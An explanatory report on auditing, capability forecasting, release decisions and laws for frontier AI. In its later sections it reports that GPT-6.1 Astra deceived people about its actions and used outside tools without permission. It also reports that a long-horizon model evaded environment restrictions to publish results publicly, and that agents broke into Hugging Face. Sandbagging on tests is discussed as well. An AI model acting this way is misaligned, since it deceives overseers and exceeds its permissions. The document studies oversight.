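To look for undisclosed models, auditors would compare records of computer use with the training runs the company has declared. The two would have to match very closely, because even a small unexplained share of the compute could hide the training of a frontier model. In a hypothetical case, suppose a company runs a million chips for a year, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP a second, and 1 per cent of the compute remains unexplained. That 1 per cent is about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than Anthropic used in any single run for most of its 2026 models.

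The second obstacle is that the records an outsider most needs often contain the company's most sensitive secrets. Zero-knowledge proofs might solve this by letting a company prove a statement about its data without revealing the data, but they are still too slow for practical use at this scale. The third obstacle is that a company can change its systems at any time, so the checks have to run continuously.

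In January, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon, but they called both dates uncertain. AAL-3 also requires someone other than the audited company to pay, and there is no settled system for that.

### Assessments in 2025 and 2026

At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had only the same access as the public. Those with early access rarely got it more than a few weeks before launch, and many had only days to finish their work. They also ran into low query limits, model updates during tests, and developers who swapped in weaker models under heavy load without telling them.

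The UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had somewhat deeper access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release. They found safety problems that the developers then fixed. METR and Apollo Research, which specialises in tests for deception, also ran pilots with companies. As far as Brundage and colleagues knew, even these engagements went no further than testing models through an interface, using versions that did not refuse requests, reading the models' written reasoning and some internal documents, conducting one staff interview, and receiving private assurances from the company.

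Governments seldom publish detailed reports on their assessments, although the British institute publishes more than most. It has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, compared with about 21 to 50 people at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo, both non-profits. Private evaluators mostly work under confidential contracts that often limit what they can publish.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the best-documented examples of deeper access. In October 2025, METR (2025) reviewed a report on whether Anthropic's models might sabotage the company's work. METR read redacted and unredacted drafts, obtained further evidence in writing and in conversation, and found the redactions justified on balance. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits. METR still had to assume that Anthropic was answering many of its questions in good faith.

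When METR (2026) reviewed the equivalent report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March, it published separate reviews of the original and revised versions, so readers could see what had changed. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), in which METR thanks them for more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier engagements.

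A review from May shows why the right to publish matters. Anthropic had argued, partly from a staff survey, that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research. METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. If METR had published only a pass, readers would have learned that the conclusion was probably right but not that Anthropic's argument for it was inadequate.

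An auditor who gets more access in one engagement may not get it in the next. For Mythos 5.1 in September, METR relied mainly on scores and answers that Anthropic supplied, which is closer to AAL-1 than to AAL-2.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

On 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed that all leading developers give outside evaluators ongoing access comparable to an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how the company trains them. He cited banking as a precedent, since government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee.

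Six days later, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting company Accenture. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Anthropic also acknowledges in it that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team this access (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team's six members have company equipment and workspace (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. But it can redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information. Amodei promised that Anthropic would not redact a finding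 merely because it was unfavourable. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards told Krywko that redactions would still be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

The first result, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out on 5 November and gives METR's main conclusions about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

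Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since competitors would want evidence of what speeds up research. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers cannot judge whether METR chose the right one. Embedding gave the evaluators more information, but the public still has to trust their judgement. A second auditor could read the unredacted version and state whether it supports the published conclusion, much as METR did for Anthropic's report in 2025.

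Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Sharing an office with Anthropic's staff may strengthen such ties. Chiodo warns that auditors who go to staff drinks on Friday nights will find it harder to criticise people who have become their friends.

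METR's review in May is evidence that it can criticise Anthropic publicly despite these ties. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic can end METR's access, whereas a bank cannot remove its supervisors. The arrangement therefore falls short of AAL-3, which requires secure authority to examine anything, although the evaluators may see more than an AAL-1 auditor would.

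### Who pays, chooses and accredits the auditor

Financial auditing shows how fees can threaten an auditor's independence. Arthur Andersen earned $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million from consulting for it, so a harsh audit could have cost the firm both sources of income. Enron later collapsed in an accounting scandal. Some rules for accountants now treat a client as a threat to the firm's independence if it provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of the firm's fees.

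AI auditors will find that limit hard to meet. A single AAL-2 audit costing $1 million would provide 20 per cent of a small auditor's $5 million income, and there are few frontier developers to spread the work across. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could take on clients outside frontier AI.

Philanthropists and developers currently fund most assessments. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture but considers pooled or government funding better. Insurers could also pay, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk, but an insurer has less reason to care about a catastrophe much larger than its policy covers. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular funding model because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work.

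Who chooses the auditor may matter even more than who pays. Even if the fee does not depend on the result, an auditor may soften a finding to win the next contract or keep its access. Developers now choose their own evaluators and negotiate each contract privately. Funding audits through a levy on all frontier developers, and having an independent body assign the auditors, would address the problems of both payment and selection. Standard contract terms would be a smaller step, but would at least make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor.

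No organization yet accredits frontier AI auditors. The AI Evaluator Forum, which METR, Transluce, SecureBio and others founded in December 2025, has published a first standard, AEF-1. It requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and bars payment that depends on the result. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage calls it an early "bronze standard". He also wants an AI equivalent of the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which was created after the Enron scandal, inspects financial auditors and can discipline them. The AI body would set standards and revoke the accreditation of auditors who did poor work.

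Strict conflict-of-interest rules could leave too few qualified auditors, because many experts own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would therefore bar only lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit and have everyone else disclose theirs. Demand for auditors will also grow quickly, because six companies have agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026.

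A company can have an internal audit team that reports separately from the people who build its models. The team can see sensitive material every day without creating a new risk of leaks, and it can find problems early. Outside auditors can save time by using the team's records, provided they repeat a sample of the checks. But the team's members depend on the company for their jobs. Before the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which killed 346 people, Boeing had certified 96 per cent of the aircraft's parts itself. In internal surveys, 39 per cent of the employees who represented the regulator perceived undue pressure from management. An internal team should report to the board, and its approval should not count as independent assurance.

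### Protecting secrets during an audit

Companies have good reason to limit access, because thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier companies. Auditors also need to keep their tests secret, because a developer that sees the tests can train its next model on them.

| Concern | Proposed remedy | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Someone could steal the weights | Auditors work on company premises, or in a secure enclave that hides the model from them and their tests from the company | A trial with Anthropic and the UK institute covered only small systems that were not in use |
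| An auditor could carry secrets to a competitor | Confidentiality agreements, penalties, and separate teams that each see one part | A problem that spans several parts is easier to miss |
| Safety evidence is mixed with trade secrets | An AI system summarises the documents for the auditor | The auditor has to trust the summary |
| Privacy or export laws restrict who may see the data | Background checks and vetting | Fewer people qualify |
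| The developer could train on the auditor's tests | A promise not to keep or train on them, and hidden markers that reveal later use | Companies often decline to give a guarantee |

Most of the simpler measures are already common in company mergers and computer security, so secrecy alone does not justify restricting auditors to a public interface. If a company refuses access without an adequate reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors may. The audit report should at least state which claim the auditor could not check.

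### What the report must state

An audit report should begin by stating which systems and risks the auditor examined, what the auditor left out, and why. It should then state the assurance level, the access and time the auditor had, what the auditor took on trust, and who paid. It should give the reasoning behind each conclusion and any reservations about it. The company should be able to correct factual errors in a draft, and the auditor should record any objections and how it dealt with them. The board should get the full report, and the public should get a summary that the auditor confirms is fair.

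The assurance level matters because readers tend to expect too much of an audit. Many people believe a financial audit guarantees the absence of fraud, although auditors promise only reasonable assurance and have a weak record of detecting deliberate deception. An AI auditor working at AAL-1 or AAL-2 should state plainly that the audit was not designed to catch a company that lies.

Readers can just as easily misread an audit's scope. An auditor may correctly find that a company's main product is safe while the company's engineers use a more capable model internally with fewer restrictions. An auditor who reports on one version with one set of filters and tools should not imply anything about other versions or setups.

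The conclusion also needs an expiry date and a list of changes that would end it sooner. An invented statement for the hacking model might read: "Over four weeks in March, we tested version 3 with and without refusals. We accepted the company's account of its training data without checking it. Our conclusion expires on 30 September, or earlier if the company trains the model further, gives it a new tool or relaxes a filter, or if the model's score on the same 100 exercises rises by more than 5 points." The company would have to report such changes, and at AAL-2 or above the auditor would also check for some of them.

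Different parts of an audit go out of date at different speeds. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing a company's governance and safety culture once or twice a year, reviewing training runs, releases and incidents as they happen, and monitoring the live system's behaviour and settings automatically. There is no agreed standard yet for how large a change should trigger a new audit, so auditors have to set their own limits in each report. Once a conclusion has lapsed, the auditor should mark it as expired wherever the company still cites it.

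## Comparing the forecast with the results and deciding on release

Whoever decides on a release should have both the audit of the finished model and the forecast the developer wrote before testing it. If the model's score is close to the forecast, the developer probably understands what its training produces. If the score is far off, the developer was wrong about the training, the model or the test, and needs to find out which before relying on its other forecasts, even if the score is below every threshold.

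### Registering and scoring the forecast

Nobody should be able to adjust a forecast after seeing the results, so the developer can give a dated copy to someone outside the team, such as the auditor, before the first test. The copy should specify the version of the test, the tools, the number of attempts, the interval, and what the developer will do at each range of scores. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies behind the frontier, has the developer consult an outside auditor every three to six months about its scaling laws or its estimates of when it will reach a threshold. After a few rounds, the auditor can see whether the estimates keep moving in the same direction.

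One way to score the forecast is the interval score, where lower is better:

Interval score = width of the interval + (2/α) × distance from the result to the nearest end

The last term is zero if the result falls inside the interval. α is the share of results that the forecaster expects to fall outside. For an 80 per cent interval, α is 0.2, and each percentage point between the result and the interval adds ten to the score. A forecaster who always gives an interval from 0 to 100 per cent never misses but always gets a poor score of 100.

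Suppose, with invented numbers, that the developer of the hacking model builds a new suite of 200 tasks for its next model. It forecasts a score of 40 per cent, with an 80 per cent interval from 30 to 52, and will require extra safeguards if the model scores 60 per cent or more. The model solves 114 tasks, or 57 per cent. The forecast's interval score is 22 + 10 × 5, or 72. A more cautious forecast, with an interval from 25 to 65, would have scored 40.

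A well-calibrated 80 per cent interval misses the result about one time in five, so a narrow miss is only weak evidence of a poor forecast. This miss was larger. If the upper half of the forecast follows a bell curve, the developer gave a score of 57 or more only about a 3.5 per cent chance. A longer record is better evidence of the forecaster's skill than any single result. Out of 20 independent forecasts with well-calibrated 80 per cent intervals, about 16 intervals should contain the result, and there is only about a 3 per cent chance that 12 or fewer will.

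If a model scores far above the forecast, the developer should investigate why, whatever it decides about release. It can test the model on new tasks to check whether the old ones leaked into the training data, and rerun the original suite with the same tools and number of attempts that the forecast specified. If the score holds up, the model is more capable than predicted, and a biology forecast made with the same method may also be too low. A score far below the forecast needs investigating too, because refusals, broken tools or sandbagging may have caused it.

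### More tests, stronger safeguards or delay

The 95 per cent interval for the model's score runs from about 50 to 64 per cent, so the developer cannot rule out that the model has reached the threshold. It should have decided before testing what to do in this case. For 200 independent tasks, the rule might be:

| Score | 95% interval | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 53% or less | Entirely below 60% | Use the ordinary safeguards |
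| Between 53% and 67% | Includes 60% | Treat the model as having reached the threshold |
| 67% or more | Entirely above 60% | Record that the model has reached the threshold |

When a result is unclear, rerunning the original 200 tasks with better tools, a larger budget or further training is quicker than adding new ones. If the score stayed at 57 per cent, the developer would need about 1,050 tasks to bring the top of the interval below 60 per cent, and writing another 850 realistic hacking tasks could take months. If the rerun raises the score to 67 per cent, the result is clear. If the score does not rise, the developer has better evidence about elicitation but still has the uncertainty that comes from using only 200 tasks.

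Averaging the test result with the developer's forecast would also be a mistake here, because the test has given good reason to distrust the forecast. Based on the test alone, there is roughly a one in five chance that the true success rate is above 60 per cent. Averaging in the forecast in the standard way would reduce this to about one in 20.

With stronger safeguards that someone has tested against determined attackers, the developer no longer has to argue about a few percentage points. Delaying the release gives the developer time to build and test them, but it loses sales and means defenders get the model later. In this example, the developer should rerun the suite with more effort, build the safeguards meant for a model above the threshold, and hold back the release until those safeguards pass their tests.

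OpenAI used all three responses with GPT-6 Astra. On 18 August 2026, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited preliminary evidence that the model might meet the Critical threshold for hacking. The same day, Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources towards safety. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the extra compute for its new monitoring at about 20 per cent. By 1 September, after more tests, the company had concluded that Astra met the threshold, and its *Path to Astra* announced stronger safeguards for the release.

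Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The company cannot release a model at the High level until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. At the Critical level, it also requires such safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. "Sufficiently" leaves a lot to judgement, and leadership can overrule the advisers. Both are good reasons to write down the actions for each score in advance.

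### How to set a safety margin

Early company frameworks measured the safety margin in effective compute. The margin is the buffer divided by the testing interval. Anthropic's 2023 policy had a sixfold buffer and tests at every fourfold increase, so its margin was a factor of 1.5. Testing at every doubling would have made it a factor of three.

Better post-training can make a model more capable without a larger pretraining run, so Anthropic's policy also required tests every three months. METR's template pairs the fourfold interval with a full assessment at least every six months. Epoch AI's central estimate was that reasoning training improved models as much as a tenfold increase in compute would, which is more than Anthropic's entire buffer. If a company failed to count such a gain, its model could still have gone from safe to dangerous between two tests.

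Companies now mostly tie safeguards to capability levels. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses the High and Critical levels and does not depend on legal compute thresholds, unlike its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to meet legal duties. Anthropic asks developers for a strong argument for safety at each threshold. Part of the safety margin now comes from how a company handles uncertainty. For example, OpenAI strengthened Astra's safeguards before it was certain of the model's level.

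A rule about doubt is hard to check unless the company also gives numbers. METR suggests publishing early-warning scores low enough that a developer can be confident a model scoring below them has not reached the dangerous level. In the invented example, the cutoff of 53 per cent allows only for chance. Suppose that better tools and prompts usually add 8 points in the six months before the next assessment. Because these improvements only raise scores, the developer should subtract all 8 points and set the early warning at 45 per cent.

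The original forecast implied about a 30 per cent chance of a score above 45. That early-warning level would have given the developer reason to start building safeguards before training ended, when a delay would have been less disruptive.

### Stating and defending the assumptions

A margin that covers known errors does not help if the test measures the wrong thing. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that regulators should require developers to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations and defend them to outside experts. They list three assumptions for existing models and seven for forecasts of future ones. The table applies the most important of these assumptions to the hacking model.

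| Assumption | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The developer has considered every serious way to use the model for an attack | Outside specialists looked for other ways and found none |
| A model that fails the tasks would also fail at a real attack | No earlier model failed the tasks and then broke into well-protected software |
| Testers drew out the model's full ability | Scores stopped rising with more attempts, better tools and further training |
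| Early signs appear well before the dangerous ability | Several past models showed the signs long before the ability |
| The forecast covered everything that changed | Records of data, training methods and tools match the forecast file |
| Forecasts are accurate enough to act on | A record of scored forecasts |

The miss in the invented example counts directly against the last assumption. Barnett and Thiergart noted in 2024 that forecasters had no track record to support it. Some forecasts have now been scored, such as OpenAI's preregistered predictions for GPT-5.4, but too few to show that anyone can reliably forecast a dangerous skill.

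Barnett and Thiergart think developers may eventually be able to justify some assumptions about human misuse, since specialists can imagine much of what a human attacker would try. They are much more doubtful about a model that acts by itself, because it might find a route that no person had considered and that doesn't require the tested skills. It might also underperform on the test on purpose.

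They would let regulators halt development, and some kinds of deployment, if the tests show unacceptable danger or the developer can't justify its assumptions. They think nobody can yet justify several of these assumptions, so a strict version of this rule could stop most frontier development. People who think a catastrophe is likely may welcome that, while others will think the burden of proof is too high. They also argue that tests are still useful when the assumptions fail, but can't then support a claim of safety. A milder rule follows from this, under which a developer that can't defend its elicitation, for example, could still publish its scores but would have to base its case for release on safeguards.

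A safety case puts such an argument into a form that reviewers can check. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* defines safety cases as "comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk", like those used in aviation and nuclear power. The developer starts with a claim, such as "releasing this model will not substantially increase serious cyberattacks", then breaks it into smaller claims and gives the evidence and assumptions for each.

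The developer cannot use the simplest argument, that the hacking model lacks the necessary ability, because the interval for the model's score includes the threshold. It can instead argue that its safeguards would stop attackers even if the model has the ability. It then has to show that the filters work, that the weights are hard to steal, and that staff would notice and stop an attack in progress. This argument hardly depends on the 57 per cent score, so the reviewers should spend most of their time on the safeguards.

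Developers can also write a safety case before they train a model. In METR's template, the developer must use test results, scaling laws and transcripts to show that its next increase in scale will not take a model past a dangerous threshold without the necessary safeguards. A third party must approve the safety case, and the developer may not train beyond what the case allows. A large forecasting error should suspend the approval, because the scaling laws were part of the evidence.

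On 28 September 2026, OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of ability brings complexity that is hard to anticipate. This is a fair concern, but an incomplete written argument is still easier to criticise than a decision with no published argument.

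### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

The same day, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October. Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was worse than its predecessor in two areas.

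One was deception, as the model was not always honest about which actions it had taken. The other was what OpenAI calls scope authorisation. The model would continue with a task without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) quotes Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects, though she does not specify the bar in her statement.

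OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which was at the Critical level for hacking, with extra safeguards, but held back its successor because of how that model behaved. This is good evidence that tests can change a commercial decision, and that a standard based only on dangerous abilities would be incomplete. But outsiders cannot tell from Jain's explanation how much worse the successor was, or whether OpenAI had set a pass mark before seeing the results.

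Comparing a model with its predecessor is a practical test when nobody knows what rate of deception is acceptable, but it needs a large sample. If each model were tested in 1,000 sessions and the rate of deception rose from 2 to 3 per cent, the difference could easily be due to chance. The comparison also assumes that the predecessor was acceptable, so the developer should set an absolute limit as well.

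A developer that cancels a release still has to decide whether staff may use the model. Ray (2026) writes in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Jain told reporters development had to be safe inside the company as well as for users. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate protections for research, internal use and public release. A release decision should likewise state what happens to a rejected model.

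OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 and released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, seven weeks later. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on deception and a log of changes to the card. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that the company placed the model at High for self-improvement. GPT-6 Astra had been below that level in September, so a conclusion about one version can be wrong for another less than three months later.

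The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) notes that Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had joined other industry leaders earlier in September in calling for slower development and stronger safety measures. That month, Amodei proposed giving outside evaluators employee-like access, which would let them examine a new model after training and how the company trained it. If these evaluators also held the registered forecast and saw the first scores when the developer did, the company could not quietly drop an embarrassing comparison.

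### Changes that should reopen the decision

Some failures will appear only in use, even after careful tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, it did things that the company's existing tests had missed. In one case, staff told it to post its results only on Slack, an internal messaging service. It spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions on its environment, then published the results on a public website, following the benchmark's instructions.

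OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious evasion in the following weeks. Replaying known failures is a sensible minimum before restoring access, though it cannot show how the model will behave in new situations.

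A list of assumptions also helps a developer decide when to reopen a release decision. The developer should reopen it whenever a change gives reason to doubt one of those assumptions.

| Change | Assumption now in doubt | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Further training or new tools | The tested model is the one people use | Ability and behaviour tests |
| Longer runs or more computation per task | The test budget was large enough | The hardest tasks, at the new budget |
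| A better prompting or training method, from anyone | Testers drew out the full ability | Tasks for any skill near a threshold |
| Weaker filters or a new group of users | The safeguards suit the people with access | Attacks on the safeguards |
| An incident that the tests missed | The tests resemble real use | New tests based on the incident |
| A related model far above its forecast | The forecasting method works | Every forecast made with that method |
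| Six months with no other trigger | Outside methods have not improved much | A short version of the assessment |

The developer can often start with a small check. For example, if it gives the model one new tool, it might rerun the 200 hacking tasks and do a full assessment only if the score passes the early-warning level. After a serious incident, it should restrict access before investigating. Publishing the weights requires a completely new decision, because the developer cannot withdraw the model if a later test shows that the decision was wrong.

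## What laws and voluntary agreements require

A developer could skip most of the steps described so far without breaking any law. The European Union and California already regulate the most powerful models, New York will do so from 1 January 2027, and six American companies have made voluntary promises to the White House. Of these, only the European rules call for developers to estimate when their models will become more dangerous. California and New York mainly require developers to publish their own procedures and report serious incidents.

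### The European AI Act and its Code of Practice

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act (2024) has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will. In effect, a provider has to forecast its compute before a large run. It can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

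Providers of these models must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act doesn't specify which tests to use. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which independent experts wrote at the Commission's invitation, gives more detail. Companies that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while others must show this another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

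The safety chapter covers four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. For each, a company defines measurable risk tiers, which work much like capability thresholds. It runs lighter tests at set points during development and a full assessment before release. It must then decide whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin for poor elicitation and later improvements. It must also send a report on the model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies.

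The Code lists question sets, agent tasks, red-teaming and uplift trials as possible methods and lets the company choose among them. But it requires testers to guard against sandbagging and to put as much effort into elicitation as a realistic attacker would. A developer that ran the 200 tasks on the hacking model once with basic tools would probably fail this requirement, whatever the model scored.

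Signatories must also have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate the model, with two exceptions. The first covers a model that is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. The second applies when a company has searched early for evaluators, for example through a public call, and found none who qualify. That company may go ahead, but must count the missing check as extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. Because there are so few qualified auditors, companies could rely on the second exception often, so the AI Office should ask each company that uses it for a record of the search.

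The Code comes closest to requiring a capability forecast in its rules on risk tiers. A company must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys and joint forecasts with other companies. It must also explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

A developer might write that it is 80 per cent confident its models will reach the next risk tier for cyberattacks between March 2027 and June 2028. This warning is useful to the people who build safeguards, but it is weaker than a forecast of test scores because the company partly controls the date by deciding when to train. The Code also doesn't require anyone to score the estimate afterwards, so a company could be wrong every year without having to change its method. The AI Office could fix this by asking for the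 old estimates alongside each new one.

The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. The AI Office had promised that, for the preceding year, it would treat signatories that did not yet fully comply as acting in good faith. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a company to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine a provider, including for refusing access, up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

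These are strong powers, but neither the Act nor the Code sets a pass mark. To penalise a weak evaluation, the Commission would have to argue that it fell short of the state of the art, which is hard to establish when methods change every few months. A refusal to provide documents or access would be much easier to prove.

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. According to the National Law Review, it covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The main duties apply to "large" developers, whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

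A large developer must publish and follow a framework for assessing catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. With each new frontier model, it must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments. It must send summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models to the state. The California Legislature exempted these summaries from public records requests.

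The law requires developers to explain whether and how they manage the risks, but according to a California Assembly analysis, it prescribes no particular standards. It doesn't require a forecast or any named test. Companies must describe how they use outside evaluators and disclose how far outsiders took part in an assessment, but they may answer that none did. An earlier version of the bill would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

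California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, according to the law firm Steptoe. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, that is about 0.005 per cent of revenue, and no more than a single AAL-2 audit might cost. The law also gives companies a reason to be vague, because it is much harder to prove that a developer broke a promise to "consider relevant evaluations" than that it broke a published threshold of 60 per cent on 200 named tasks. Minimum state requirements for the content of a framework would reduce this problem.

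New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as SB 53, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Large developers must register with the state and publish a safety framework, and all frontier developers must publish reports on their models. Like SB 53, the act lets companies choose their evaluations and does not require an outside audit. A first violation can cost up to $1 million and later ones up to $3 million, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

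New York is still building the offices that will enforce the law. Governor Kathy Hochul announced the state AI oversight office's first full-time hire only in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The office opened registration on 10 November, and a week later the attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, which takes effect in 2027.

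Incident reports could show where forecasts and audits went wrong, but California and New York define incidents narrowly. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident in New York. In California they usually have 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, California said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. New York's law has the same condition, so a similar attack might not count there either.

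OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). On 18 November, the state published recommendations that would go much further. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists state safety standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout training and use, and the power to order an emergency shutdown. The state could also limit the use of AI to design its own successors. Most of these proposals would need new legislation.

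California has passed two laws that could supply AI auditors. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. According to de Boer's *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*, the register does not have to be fully running until 1 January 2029. If legislators made audits compulsory before then, developers would have to choose auditors without the register.

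Supporters of the present approach think it is too early for detailed rules. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws by letting companies design their own practices and having the government check their claims. But they also think California needs more capacity for evaluation. The state will have trouble comparing companies' reports without common tests and verifying them without auditors.

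### Compute thresholds

Legislators use training compute to decide which models a law covers because it is known early and easy to check, but this only works if models trained with more compute are more dangerous. Meta's largest Llama 3 model, trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is above the European threshold and below the American ones. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that SB 53 would not cover DeepSeek's then-latest models, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack or jailbreak than similar American models.

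Anthropic's Sam McCandlish disclosed on 4 December that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) links to his posts on X, and a commenter there quotes him as saying that these include "ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities". McCandlish said the figure includes post-training. SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, so these models fall below its threshold.

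Anthropic may still be covered as a company. The same commenter notes that "most" does not rule out the Mythos and Fable models having used more, and a single training run above 10²⁶ FLOP is enough to make a company a frontier developer. The law would then require Anthropic to have a framework and incident procedures, but not to publish a report for a model below the threshold. A company could therefore comply fully and still release a leading model without publishing an account of its tests.

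According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish thinks much of the recent progress in AI came from better algorithms, and that progress may speed up as AI does more of the research, even if training runs don't grow. He wants rules to account for what models can do and how much AI is accelerating research. He also blamed reliance on the compute threshold for leaving the Hugging Face attack outside regulation. California instead attributed this to its threshold for reporting incidents, so lowering the compute threshold alone would not necessarily have made the attack reportable.

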